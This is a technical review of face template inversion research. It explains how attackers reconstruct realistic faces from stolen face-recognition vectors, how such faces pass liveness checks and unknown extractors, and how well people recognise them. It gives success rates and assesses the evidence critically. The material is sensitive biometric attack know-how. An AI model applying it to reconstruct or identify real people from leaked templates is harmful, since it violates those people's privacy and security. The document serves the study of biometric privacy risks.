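The other approach is to train a network that turns a feature vector into a latent code in one pass. An early version predicted z and worked badly. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel trained a network to predict w instead. Nobody knows the correct w for a real photograph, so the network has no correct values to learn from, and it may produce values of w that StyleGAN never uses.

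Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel dealt with this by training a second network, called a critic, to distinguish the new codes from StyleGAN's own. The mapping network learns to produce codes that the critic can't tell from real ones, while a pixel loss and an identity loss train it to make the finished picture resemble the right person. With white-box access to ArcFace, 86.82% of the reconstructions passed the same-image test on LFW at a FAR of 0.1%, compared with 0.02% without the critic.

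In the same year, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, in *Inversion of Deep Facial Templates using Synthetic Data*, used StyleGAN to generate the training faces, so they knew the correct w for each one. This version reached 85.84% in the same test, but again only 0.02% when they left the known codes out of the training. An attacker also needs no real photographs to train it.

The two approaches suit different thieves:

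| | Searching for a code | Learning a mapping |
|---|---|---|
| **Work in advance** | None beyond obtaining a generator | Training a network for each extractor |
| **Work for each face** | Hundreds of generated pictures or more | One pass, in a fraction of a second |
| **Access to the extractor** | The attacker must keep submitting pictures during the search | The attacker needs vectors for the training pictures, and in these studies also the inside of that extractor or another one |
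| **Typical failure** | A face that matches only in the extractor used for the search | A code outside the generator's normal range, or a poor guess for an unusual face |

An attacker who wants to reconstruct one person's face can search the generator's inputs for a face that matches the stolen template. An attacker with a million templates from the same system would do better to train a mapping from templates to generator inputs. *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face* (Shahreza, 2023) combined the two methods by learning a mapping to a 3D face generator and then searching for the best camera angle. The search raised the success rate by up to 17 percentage points.

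Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel compared their mapping with both searches on ArcFace vectors from LFW, with black-box access and at a FAR of 0.1%. The table compares each reconstruction with the original photograph. The last row shows how often each system recognised a genuine second photograph of the same person.

| Method | ArcFace | ElasticFace | HRNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet-B | 40.25% | 34.39% | 7.78% | 23.85% |
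| Vendrow and Vendrow's search | 58.88% | 29.10% | 9.20% | 21.75% |
| Dong and colleagues' search | 75.31% | 50.17% | 24.72% | 41.27% |
| Mapping to StyleGAN3 | **77.16%** | **68.06%** | **28.45%** | **48.28%** |
| Second real photograph | 96.40% | 94.70% | 78.43% | 87.83% |

Vendrow and Vendrow's search beat NbNet by almost 19 points in ArcFace, the extractor it had used, but did slightly worse than NbNet in ElasticFace and Swin. The mapping scored nearly the same as Dong and colleagues' search in ArcFace. It led by 4 points in HRNet and 7 in Swin, which are better tests because neither method had used them. Its large lead in ElasticFace is not a fair comparison, because its identity loss used ElasticFace.

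The StyleGAN3 mapping was less successful than one attack that used the older design, without a pre-trained generator. Under the same conditions, ArcFace accepted 77.16% of the mapping's faces and 91.08% of the small, blurry pictures from the newer inversion network in Otroshi Shahreza's thesis. That network can output any pixel values, whereas the mapping is limited to faces that StyleGAN can produce.

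Realistic reconstructions can also help a thief pass liveness checks. Dong and colleagues sent 150 reconstructions to each of three commercial services that judge from a single picture whether a face is live. The services passed 133, 93 and 147 of them, compared with 0, 71 and 0 of 150 NbNet pictures. The researchers uploaded the files directly, so the test doesn't show that a printed copy held up to a camera would pass.

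### Adapting a ready-made face model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Some diffusion models also take a feature vector as input, so that the picture shows a particular person.

Arc2Face is a model of this kind, trained on 42 million photographs to generate faces from the vectors of one extractor. A thief with vectors from another extractor would seem to need a new version of the model, which few could afford to train.

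Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) avoided this in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* by translating the vectors instead. Their adapter is a single linear layer, which computes each number of the new vector as a weighted sum of the numbers in the stolen one. To train it, they ran the same photographs through both extractors and adjusted the weights until the translated vectors came close to the ones Arc2Face takes as input.

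A translation this simple works only if the two extractors record much the same information, arranged differently. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* supports this with results from another diffusion model. In one test, four other extractors accepted an average of 7.5% of the faces when the model received the stolen vectors untranslated, and 83.7% when a small network translated them first. The StyleGAN3 mapping scored 72.7%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above because the test used a different collection, CelebA-HQ, and a FAR of 1%.

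On LFW at a FAR of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 95.71% of the adapter's faces in the same-image test. HRNet accepted 76.24% of them and Swin 86.70%, almost as often as they accepted genuine second photographs. They accepted only 28% and 48% of the StyleGAN3 mapping's faces. Both methods had the advantage that their reconstructions were compared with the photographs they came from.

The gain over the oldest methods is larger than Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues suggest. Their comparison labels every result as measured at a FAR of 0.1%, but the figures for NbNet and both StyleGAN searches are the ones Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had published for a FAR of 1%, where more pictures pass.

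Some of the adapter's success may come from overlap between the people in LFW and those in Arc2Face's training data. Many people in LFW are celebrities, and Arc2Face's 42 million training photographs could include some of them. I don't expect this to explain a gap of almost 50 points in HRNet, but no result here rules it out.

Training the adapter on 10,000 photographs took about six seconds once the researchers had computed the vectors. When trained on only 600 photographs, the adapter still got 90.78% of its faces past ArcFace. Limiting how many pictures outsiders can submit to the extractor would therefore prevent this attack only if the limit were very low.

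### DiffMI: a search with no training for each target

*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids even this short training. It returns to searching, using a diffusion model that generates random faces and takes no feature vector. The model's latent code is the starting noise, which has as many numbers as the finished picture, or 196,608 for a picture 256 pixels on each side.

The attack has three stages:

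1. The attacker generates a pool of starting codes and keeps those that look like proper random noise and give a clear face. The same pool serves for every victim and every extractor.
2. For each stolen vector, the attacker picks the few codes in the pool whose faces are already most similar to it.
3. The attacker changes these codes in small steps to bring the face's vector closer to the stolen one, and stops once the similarity is as high as two real photographs of one person ever reach.

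The small steps matter because a code that no longer resembles random noise produces halos and patches in the picture. When Wang and colleagues used ArcFace to search directly from a random code, without their precautions, ArcFace accepted the results in 99.56% of different-image tests but FaceNet accepted them in only 61.33%. With DiffMI, which also used ArcFace for the search, FaceNet's rate rose to 91.03%.

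Wang and colleagues say that stopping early also keeps the search from overfitting the picture to the extractor, but in their own test, the rule didn't seem to make the faces transfer better. Without it, the success rate across four extractors rose slightly, from 84.42% to 85.31%, and the search took about twice as long.

With white-box access, DiffMI needs about 1,300 queries to the extractor and 98 to 256 seconds for each face. The newer inversion network from Otroshi Shahreza's thesis took a day and a half to train on two graphics cards, with 6.4 million queries, and works for only one extractor. Training that network takes less graphics-card time than running DiffMI once there are more than about 1,000 to 2,600 faces to reconstruct. DiffMI therefore suits a thief with a few victims, or with records from many systems.

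The search takes much more work with black-box access. In a test against PartialFace, an extractor designed to resist inversion, about 40% of victims became recognisable to ArcFace after 20,000 queries, and the gains slowed after 100,000. The adapter takes far less work in that situation, provided that the thief has a model like Arc2Face.

DiffMI's success rates are not comparable with the adapter's. Wang and colleagues set each extractor's threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, rather than at a FAR of 0.1%, and averaged the results over four extractors.

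### CLIP-FTI: predicting descriptions of the face

Making better use of the vector can also improve a reconstruction. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLIP-FTI* that faces made with StyleGAN from a vector alone tend to have smooth, generic eyes, noses and mouths. They tried to correct this with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with written descriptions.

For each training photograph, CLIP selects the best description of each part of the face from a prepared list of phrases about features such as eye shape and lip fullness. A small network then learns to predict these descriptions, in numerical form, from the feature vector. During the attack, the thief has no photograph and uses the predictions instead. A second network combines them with the stolen vector to produce a code for StyleGAN3.

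The predictions can't add facts about the victim, because the network computes them from the stolen vector. They can only help the second network use the information already in the vector, together with what the training photographs show about faces in general.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with the StyleGAN3 mapping on LFW at a FAR of 0.1%:

| Stolen vectors and test | StyleGAN3 mapping | CLIP-FTI |
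|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, same image | 95.01% | 99.37% |
| ArcFace, different image | 46.55% | **81.74%** |
| ElasticFace, same image | 94.86% | 94.35% |
| ElasticFace, different image | 58.61% | 59.56% |

The jump from 47% to 82% is remarkable because most methods struggle to match a different photograph. But predicted descriptions bring almost no gain with ElasticFace vectors, and it isn't clear why their benefit depends so much on the extractor.

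CLIP-FTI's 82% also depends on one design choice, which is to use the stolen vector to decide how much weight each description gets. Simply joining the descriptions to the vector gave a rate of 47.12%, hardly better than without them. A second table in the paper gives the complete method 72.29% instead of 81.74%, although the method's image-quality scores are identical in both tables. The true gain may well be large, but I'd want another group to repeat the experiment before relying on either figure.

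The table also shows why results from different papers should be compared with care. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reported 77.16% for their mapping on LFW with the same two extractors and FAR, while Dai and colleagues report 95.01%, probably because they built their comparisons and set their thresholds differently.

### A realistic face may be the wrong face

When a vector contains little information about a person's hair, an inversion network trained to match pixels produces a blurred average of the hairstyles that would fit the vector. Viewers can tell from the blur that the hair is a guess. A pre-trained generator produces a definite haircut with individual strands, whether or not the vector contains any information about hair.

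Wang and colleagues measured both realism and closeness to the original for several methods, using ArcFace vectors from LFW. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs from a set of real photographs, regardless of who is in them. LPIPS measures how much each reconstruction differs from its original. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Accepted against a different image | FID (realism) | LPIPS (closeness to the original) |
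|---|---|---|---|
| Newer inversion network | 94.96% | 89.6 | **0.49** |
| A learned StyleGAN mapping | 59.69% | 70.7 | 0.56 |
| MAP2V, a StyleGAN search | 79.22% | 89.1 | 0.57 |
| DiffMI | 94.72% | **57.5** | 0.64 |

DiffMI's pictures were the most realistic but the furthest from the originals, and the reverse was true of the inversion network's. The extractors accepted pictures from both methods about equally often.

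LPIPS penalises differences in pose and background as well as in the face itself, and the inversion network's training rewarded this kind of similarity. Wang and colleagues argue that reproducing the photograph doesn't matter if the face has the right identity. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to get past a recognition system, but an attacker who wants to find out what the victim looks like needs to know which details to trust.

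*Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* makes the problem easy to see.

A 2023 paper presents a diffusion model that generates many faces from one stolen vector. The user can set the pose directly and choose how much the faces vary. The vector doesn't determine the features that differ between faces. Those that stay the same are more likely to be right, but the model may also fill in missing information the same way every time.

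Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel looked for the parts of a reconstruction that made it match. The area around the eyes usually mattered most, followed by parts such as the nose and lips. Hair, skin texture and the general shape of the face, such as whether it was thin or chubby, often mattered little. They concluded that face vectors encode these features poorly.

Where the vector leaves facial details unclear, the generator produces the kinds of faces that were most common in its training data. Some of Dong and colleagues' failed searches reconstructed the victim as a baby or a woman. The StyleGAN3 mapping tended to fail for elderly and dark-skinned people, and the adapter sometimes got a victim's age or ethnicity wrong.

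Wang and colleagues found little sign of such bias in DiffMI's acceptance rates. Against different photographs, the rate was 93.62% for people from racial minorities and 96.62% for older people, compared with 94.72% overall. Each group had only 20 people, and the test measured whether extractors accepted the faces, not whether the faces showed the right age or ethnicity.

A thief can run a reconstruction through the extractor to check whether its vector matches the stolen one. This catches some failures, including the StyleGAN3 mapping's worst ones, whose similarity to the target was between 0.10 and 0.16. It can't catch a wrong hairstyle or a face that is twenty years too young if those features barely affect the vector. Checking those features requires a real photograph of the victim or someone who knows the victim's face.

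## Whether people would recognise the reconstructed face

The acceptance rates so far measure how often a face recognition system accepts a reconstruction as the victim. This matters to a thief trying to get into an account, but one trying to identify the account's owner may need a person to recognise the face. A reconstruction that the system accepts can still look like someone else to people.

### How a picture can match and still look wrong

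Most methods aim for a matching feature vector. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that this can produce an "adversarial face", which gets a high similarity score but doesn't look like the person, or even like a face.

A clean, realistic picture can also get a high face recognition score without closely resembling the intended person. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) compares methods that transfer one person's face onto a picture of someone else. Pictures made with a tool called InSwapper had an ArcFace similarity of 0.715 to photographs of the intended person, higher than the 0.677 for a real photograph of that person. But InSwapper kept most of the other person's jawline, and human raters preferred pictures from the paper's new method in 98% of trials.

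In *Exploring the Lands Between* (2024), people judged whether generated faces showed the same person. Their answers agreed with those of recognition systems more closely for blends of two faces than for faces optimised against one of the systems. The researchers designed the optimised faces to provoke disagreement, but searching for a picture whose vector matches a stolen template works in much the same way.

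### What a feature vector reveals besides identity

A reconstruction can reliably show only the details that the vector contains. To find out what those are, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (*Beyond Identity*, 2020) trained a network to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace vectors alone. They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

The table gives some of their results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the success rates for people with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50%.

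| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Wearing glasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Brown hair | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Pale skin | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Straight hair | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |
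| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues found that the network predicted 39 of the 113 attributes with more than 90% accuracy across both of their photo collections, from at least one extractor's vectors. They were surprised that many of these were things people can change, such as beards and glasses, which an extractor is supposed to ignore, and that the shapes of the nose and mouth, which it is supposed to rely on, were harder to predict.

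The labels may explain part of this. People rarely disagree about whether someone is wearing glasses, but they do disagree about whether a nose is big, so no method could predict that label perfectly. Terhörst and colleagues also caution that a low score doesn't prove the information is missing, since their network may have failed to find it. Some of the high scores could be partly indirect. Few men in CelebA wear lipstick, for example, so a network that recognises sex can guess fairly well who is wearing lipstick.

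Sex is the best-supported attribute. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, predicted it from ArcFace vectors with 95.8% balanced accuracy, training on one photo collection and testing on people from another. After they applied a method that hides an attribute from any linear classifier, a neural network still predicted sex with 96.0% accuracy.

Vectors also contain details of the particular photograph. Terhörst and colleagues cite a 2017 study that recovered the angle of the head. When Križaj and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the vectors of an extractor trained with ArcFace's method, the pictures still showed the original pose, lighting and expression, and sometimes the person's glasses.

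A thief who wants to know only a person's age, sex or race doesn't need to reconstruct the face. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes a network that predicts all three directly from protected templates.

### Which parts of the picture are guesses

If a reconstruction shows a bald man with a beard, he was probably bald and bearded when he enrolled, provided the method made good use of the vector. He may have shaved since. Glasses and expression also come from the enrolment photograph, so they may not match how he looks today.

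The reconstructed hair is based partly on the face vector and partly on guesswork. The vector usually reveals whether hair is grey or blond, but it is less reliable about brown hair and even less reliable about whether hair is straight. Since face vectors are largely insensitive to colour, they may record how light the hair is rather than its colour. The exact haircut, the skin tint and the clothes are mostly guesses.

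The eyes, nose and mouth are harder to classify. Their attribute scores are low, but the extractor needs information about these features, especially the area around the eyes, to tell people apart. The vector therefore constrains their appearance, even if it doesn't encode them in the terms a person would use to describe them. This constraint may or may not be tight enough for a human viewer to recognise the face. One recent method concentrates on these features.

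### LBFTI: building the face in layers

Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, argue that a single network struggles to get small facial details right while also producing hair, skin and background. LBFTI stands for layer-based facial template inversion, and it divides the work between six networks:

- Four small networks each turn the stolen vector into one part of the face: the eyebrows, eyes, nose or mouth.
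- A fifth produces the skin.
- A larger sixth network combines these layers, adds the hair and background, and outputs a complete picture, 128 pixels on each side.

Shen and colleagues trained the first five networks separately, then the sixth, and finally all six together. The sixth network also receives the stolen vector, because the separate layers lose some of the information about identity. Without this second use of the vector, ArcFace accepted 14.41% of reconstructions as matches for a different photograph, down from 95.09%.

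Training combines pixel, perceptual and identity losses. For the complete face, it also compares 40 attributes that a separate classifier predicts from the original and the reconstruction. Shen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but they seem to have computed the identity loss with the same extractor that produced the stolen vectors, which would normally require white-box access.

The table shows their results for ArcFace vectors on LFW, in the different-image test at a FAR of 0.1%. The last column is for an extractor that was not used to train LBFTI.

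| Method | Accepted by ArcFace | Accepted by ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 mapping, trained with a critic | 69.80% | 35.35% |
| StyleGAN3 mapping, trained on generated faces | 66.02% | 62.75% |
| CLIP-FTI | 62.76% | 39.04% |
| LBFTI | **95.09%** | **94.08%** |

The "25.3% improvement in TAR" that Shen and colleagues report is in percentage points, the difference between 95.09% and 69.80%. The gain for ElasticFace is larger, at 31 points over the best earlier method. CLIP-FTI, which shares several authors with LBFTI, came last in the ArcFace column, although its own paper had reported much better results for it than for the StyleGAN3 mapping.

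LBFTI's lead is smaller in harder conditions. On AgeDB, which has large age gaps, ArcFace accepted 32.99% of LBFTI's pictures, compared with 23.85% for the best earlier method. FaceNet accepted 59.54% of the LFW pictures that LBFTI made from ArcFace vectors.

### Two measures of facial detail

Shen and colleagues also wanted to measure what a human viewer would notice, so they proposed two scores that ignore everything except the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Facial Attribute Pixel Deviation (FAPD) is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels in those areas:

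FAPD = ((x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²) ÷ n

Facial Attribute Perceptual Consistency (FAPC) is a perceptual loss computed on the same areas. Lower is better for both, despite the word "consistency".

On LFW with ArcFace vectors, LBFTI scored 0.0442 on FAPD and 0.2210 on FAPC. The StyleGAN3 mapping trained with a critic scored 0.0665 and 0.2423. LBFTI had an advantage because it trains its facial-feature networks with pixel and perceptual losses, which resemble the two scores.

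Pictures can score better on these measures yet be accepted far less often by a face recognition system, as a control experiment by Shen and colleagues shows. They removed the separate layers and trained only a plain version of the final network. Its pictures scored 0.0522 and 0.2277, better than the StyleGAN3 mapping's on both measures. But ArcFace accepted only 13.59% of them when it compared them with a different photograph, while it accepted 69.80% of the mapping's.

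It isn't clear which of those two sets of pictures people would find more recognisable. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared several image-similarity measures with people's judgements of how much private information reconstructed pictures revealed. LPIPS, which compares network features much as FAPC does, ranked 14 models in an order that agreed only weakly with the human ranking (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). FAPD and FAPC would need a similar check before they could replace human viewers.

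### What the 85% means

Shen and colleagues surveyed people with an online questionnaire shared through WeChat and other social platforms. They received 200 responses and kept 156 after removing those that failed a simple attention check.

In one part, each question showed an original photograph and four reconstructions of it, one from each method in the table above. Participants had to choose "the one that you think is the most similar to the image provided". LBFTI's pictures received 85% of the votes. According to the appendix, this figure is a share of votes, although in the main text it is given as a share of participants. Younger participants chose LBFTI 95% of the time and middle-aged participants 70%.

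This is good evidence that LBFTI's pictures look more like the originals than those of the other three methods, but it can't show that they are good enough to identify anyone. One method would come out best even if all four produced poor likenesses. The participants could also see the original face, whereas a stranger who found the picture would have nothing to compare it with, and an acquaintance would have only a memory of the face.

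*Arc2Face* (2024) has the same limitation. In its study, 50 people chose which of two methods' pictures looked more like the input face, and most chose Arc2Face's.

### Tests that asked people to identify someone

Three studies asked people to match a reconstruction to the right person. Shen and colleagues included this task in another part of their questionnaire, and Wang and colleagues tested DiffMI with ten participants. The earliest study, *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022), recruited 200 people online.

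| Study | Choices | Who the wrong choices were | Correct by guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, best method | 5 pictures | Faces that a recognition system had found similar | 20% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, LFW | 3 people | People with fairly similar vectors | 33% | 80.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, LFW | 4 pictures | Random people | 25% | 91.79% |

People did much better than chance in all three tests, so the reconstructions contained information that human viewers could use. But the highest score came from the easiest test, in which Shen and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, so viewers could rule out many of them by sex, age or ethnicity. If half the photographs showed women, someone who could tell only the sex of the reconstructed face would be right about 47% of the time. The correct answer was also the photograph from which the stolen vector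 was computed, so viewers could have recognised it by a similar pose or expression.

Wang and colleagues made the choice harder by picking people whose vectors were fairly close to the target's, though not close enough to match. Several participants complained that two of the men looked too similar. The score of about 80% is more impressive because the stolen vectors came from the inversion-resistant PartialFace. But with only ten participants, the result depends heavily on who they were.

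Wang and colleagues also showed participants a reconstruction next to the target and asked whether the two were the same person. Participants said yes 71.5% of the time. The researchers don't mention any pairs of different people, so there is no way to tell how often participants would have wrongly said yes.

Wenger and colleagues came closest to a realistic search. They ran each reconstruction through a recognition system and showed participants the five closest matches, as an investigator might see them. Participants could also answer that none matched. They averaged 50% with the best of four methods, and the most successful quarter scored at least 85%. Because participants could select more than one picture, someone guessing might have scored somewhat above 20%.

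Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They expressed some confidence in 85% of their answers for the most successful method, which produced rather crude pictures. For NbNet and another trained network, whose pictures looked better but led to fewer correct matches, they did so in above 90%. Newer generators produce far more realistic faces, which could make a wrong identification even more convincing.

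The thief also needs a shortlist that includes the victim. When Wenger and colleagues searched among 5,000 people enrolled in Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services, even the best method put the right person in the top five less than 5% of the time. If people then picked correctly half the time, the search would identify fewer than one victim in forty. Amazon's service had accepted a much larger share of Keller and colleagues' images, but in one-to-one comparisons, where it checked each image against only one specified person.

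### Recognition by someone who knows the victim

None of the three studies tested friends, relatives or colleagues of the people in the pictures. An acquaintance could recognise a face without a shortlist, and might recognise the eyes even if the hair is wrong. But someone who knows the face well might also reject a picture that a stranger would accept.

To test whether people would recognise a reconstructed face, researchers would need volunteers who aren't famous and whose acquaintances agree to take part. The acquaintances would see reconstructions of people they know mixed with reconstructions of strangers, and would name each person or say they don't recognise the face. They shouldn't know in advance whose faces might appear. Real photographs of the volunteers would show how well the acquaintances do under ideal conditions, and generated faces of the same sex, age and ethnicity as the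 volunteers would show how often they name someone by mistake.

The three-step attack needs its own test with human participants, because the people in all three studies saw pictures made from exact feature vectors, and Keller and colleagues judged their images only by machine.

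## Unknown extractors, strict thresholds and other limits

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which the attacker knew which extractor had produced the stolen vectors and could run pictures through it. Someone who steals a database may not know which product generated its templates. The target system may also use a stricter match threshold than the researchers chose, or a camera that checks for a live person.

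### Why the wrong extractor gives the wrong face

Two extractors can describe a face equally well and still give it completely different numbers, because nothing in their training fixes what each number should mean. Suppose a second company's extractor records the same information as the first, but swaps the first two numbers and then reverses the sign of the second. The employee's vector (1, 2, 2) becomes (2, −1, 2), and the vector from her morning picture, (2, 1, 2), becomes (1, −2, 2). The cosine similarity between them is still 0.89, so the second system recognises her as well as the first did.

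If a thief feeds the stolen template (2, −1, 2) to an inversion network trained for the first extractor, the network produces a face that the first extractor would map to (2, −1, 2). That template's similarity to the employee's (1, 2, 2) is 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, no higher than the stranger's, so the picture shows someone else even if it is sharp and realistic.

The resemblance disappears completely in vectors of hundreds of numbers. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared vectors of the same people from different face extractors. At a FAR of 1%, the vectors matched about 1% of the time, as strangers' vectors would. They then ran the same pictures through both extractors and computed a simple linear translation from one set of vectors to the other. For people whose pictures were not used to compute it, the translation raised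 the average match rate to 97% on LFW and 64% on CFP, another collection. The extractors had recorded much the same information, arranged differently, as the Arc2Face adapter had already suggested.

Even networks trained in the same way produce incompatible vectors. Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained several copies of one network on the same photographs with the same settings. Two vectors of one person from different copies were typically less similar than vectors of two different people from the same copy. The researchers propose that, after a theft, the operator move the victim to another copy so that the stolen vector no longer matches.

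Rubab and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a thief who could run the same pictures through both copies could compute a translation between them. It also wouldn't stop a thief who had already reconstructed the face. Bhatta and colleagues had argued earlier that reconstruction requires precise knowledge of the network's design and training. That claim is too strong, because the black-box attacks on ArcFace needed only its outputs.

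### GMoE-FTI: one method for many extractors

Computing a translation still requires access to the extractor that made the stolen vectors. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement with *GMoE-FTI* ("genuine mixture of experts" and "facial template inversion"), a method that takes vectors from any extractor.

The researchers sorted the extractors published since 2015 into five families according to how training distributes the vectors in space. They used one extractor from each family for training and kept seven others for testing.

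| Family | What training does | Used in training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | Gives every vector the same length | FaceNet | None |
| Angle-linear | Controls the angles between people but not the vectors' lengths | SphereFace | None |
| Strict unit sphere | Fixes the lengths of the vectors and of the reference directions for each person | ArcFace | CosFace, CurricularFace, ElasticFace, SphereFace2, SphereFace-R, TransFace |
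| Cone-shaped | Gives clearer photographs longer vectors | MagFace | AdaFace |
| Uniform hypersphere | Spreads people evenly over the sphere | SphereFace+ | None |

Each of the five training extractors has its own expert, a small network that turns a vector into a latent code for StyleGAN3. Another network estimates the probability that the stolen vector came from each extractor. If it gives ArcFace a probability of 0.7 and MagFace 0.3, the method adds 0.7 times the ArcFace expert's code to 0.3 times the MagFace expert's. A final network adjusts the mixture, and StyleGAN3 produces the face from the result.

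The table averages the published acceptance rates on LFW.

| Source of the vectors | Test | FAR of 1% | FAR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five training extractors | Same image | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Five training extractors | Different image | 70.1% | 50.6% |
| Seven unseen extractors | Same image | **43.0%** | 32.4% |
| Seven unseen extractors | Different image | **20.1%** | 15.8% |

Shen and colleagues report that GMoE-FTI improved TAR on the unseen extractors by an average of 40%, by which they mean percentage points. This fits the same-image test at a FAR of 1%, where GMoE-FTI's rates ranged from 35% to 47%. Four earlier methods, all trained on ArcFace vectors, scored about 1% on that test, no better than photographs of random strangers. When the reconstructions were compared with a different photograph of the same person, GMoE-FTI's rates were 19% to 21%.

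A method that covers many extractors is less accurate on each than a specialised method. For ArcFace vectors, GMoE-FTI passed 57% of different-image tests at a FAR of 0.1%, while the best specialised method passed 98%.

All seven unseen extractors belong to families that the method had met in training, six of them to ArcFace's. The test therefore doesn't show how the method would handle an extractor of a new kind. But family resemblance can't explain the method's success, since the ArcFace expert on its own scored about 1% on each of ArcFace's six relatives. It scored so low because a family is defined only by the overall shape of the cloud of vectors, which doesn't determine which direction in the cloud stands for which face.

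To find this out, Rubab and colleagues needed pictures that both extractors had processed. It is hard to see how GMoE-FTI could learn it from a single vector produced by an unfamiliar extractor, and Shen and colleagues don't explain it. The 43% is provisional until another group repeats the experiment.

They also report that the method reduces both FAPD and FAPC, their measures of error in the facial features, by 2%, but their detailed results contradict this for FAPD. GMoE-FTI's FAPD was worse than the earlier methods' average for all six unseen extractors on which they could run those methods. With AdaFace vectors, its FAPD was 0.052, against 0.039 for CLIP-FTI, even though CLIP-FTI's faces matched the victims no more often than strangers' faces would.

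### Guessing the extractor from a stolen vector

In Tangari and colleagues' study, the attacker has no access to the system's extractor and tries to identify it among publicly available ones.

A classifier can often tell from a vector which extractor produced it. With four candidate face extractors, it named the right one between 79% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the vector's length and whether the attacker cropped and aligned pictures as the system did. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers then adapted 105 general-purpose image networks to faces and repeated the test. The classifier was right at least 96% of the time, with up to 39 candidates for each vector length.

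The attacker then trains an inversion network for the extractor that the classifier predicted. If the real extractor isn't in the collection, that prediction must be wrong. To measure the effect of a wrong prediction, Tangari and colleagues always trained the inversion network for an extractor called ResNet50 and varied the one that produced the stolen vectors. The table gives acceptance rates at a FAR of 1% for an attacker with no pictures of the victims.

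| Extractor that made the vectors | Same image | Different image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, as guessed | 32.0% | 29.8% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.53% | 11.05% |
| ResNeXt | 13.54% | 9.89% |
| DenseNet | 11.98% | 9.16% |
| SENet50 | 6.88% | 3.81% |

A wrong guess reduced the attacker's successes in the same-image test by between half and four-fifths. Some of the faces made from DenseNet and SENet50 vectors were of the wrong sex.

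All the rates are still above the 1% expected for strangers, which is surprising because Rubab and colleagues found no resemblance between untranslated vectors. Tangari and colleagues attribute ResNet50V2's relatively good result to its similar design, but Bhatta and colleagues found that even an identical design does not make vectors compatible, so the reason remains unclear.

Operators often train a public extractor further on their own pictures, which moves its vectors away from those the attacker can reproduce. Training on 10,000 to 15,000 additional pictures reduced same-image acceptance only from 38% to 35%. Training on 55,000 to 60,000 reduced it to 7% and also made the classifier much less reliable at identifying the original extractor.

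The absolute acceptance rates reflect an early inversion network that produced images only 64 pixels wide. Even when the attacker identified the extractor correctly, acceptance ranged from 13% for FaceNet to 88% for SENet50. The relative losses are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

### When only part of the template leaks

A thief may know the extractor but get only some of a template's numbers, for example because the operator splits each template between several servers. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel removed randomly chosen numbers from 512-number vectors and trained inversion networks on the rest. They assumed that the attacker had white-box access and knew the original positions of the remaining numbers.

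The table gives the success rates against the breached system, for ArcFace at a FAR of 0.1%.

| Share of the template stolen | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.58% | 12.26% |
| 20% | 87.32% | 47.76% |
| 50% | 96.13% | 80.89% |
| 90% | 96.57% | 84.77% |

About 100 of the 512 numbers in a template were enough to reconstruct an acceptable face for most people in LFW. The numbers contain overlapping information, so losing four-fifths of them removes far less than four-fifths of the information about identity. Splitting templates between five servers would offer little protection against a thief who breached one server and knew the extractor. Splitting them between ten would offer more, especially for people whose pictures are as hard to match as those in AgeDB.

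### Strict thresholds

Most of this research sets the FAR at 0.1%. Banks and border agencies may want a much lower rate, which requires a stricter threshold and leaves less room for errors in a reconstruction.

Jung, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this at three settings in *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their attacker has white-box access to the extractor that made the stolen vector, but not to the target system's extractor. The method runs many StyleGAN searches at once and uses an additional extractor to choose a result that is likely to match on other extractors too. The researchers compared the reconstructed faces with different photographs of the victims, using extractors that the search had not used. The rates for real photographs are in brackets.

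| Photo collection | FAR of 1% | FAR of 0.1% | FAR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 97.36% (99.95%) | 92.13% (99.82%) | 73.04% (97.03%) |
| CFP-FP, frontal and profile views | 76.29% (87.05%) | 57.25% (75.13%) | 36.85% (60.26%) |
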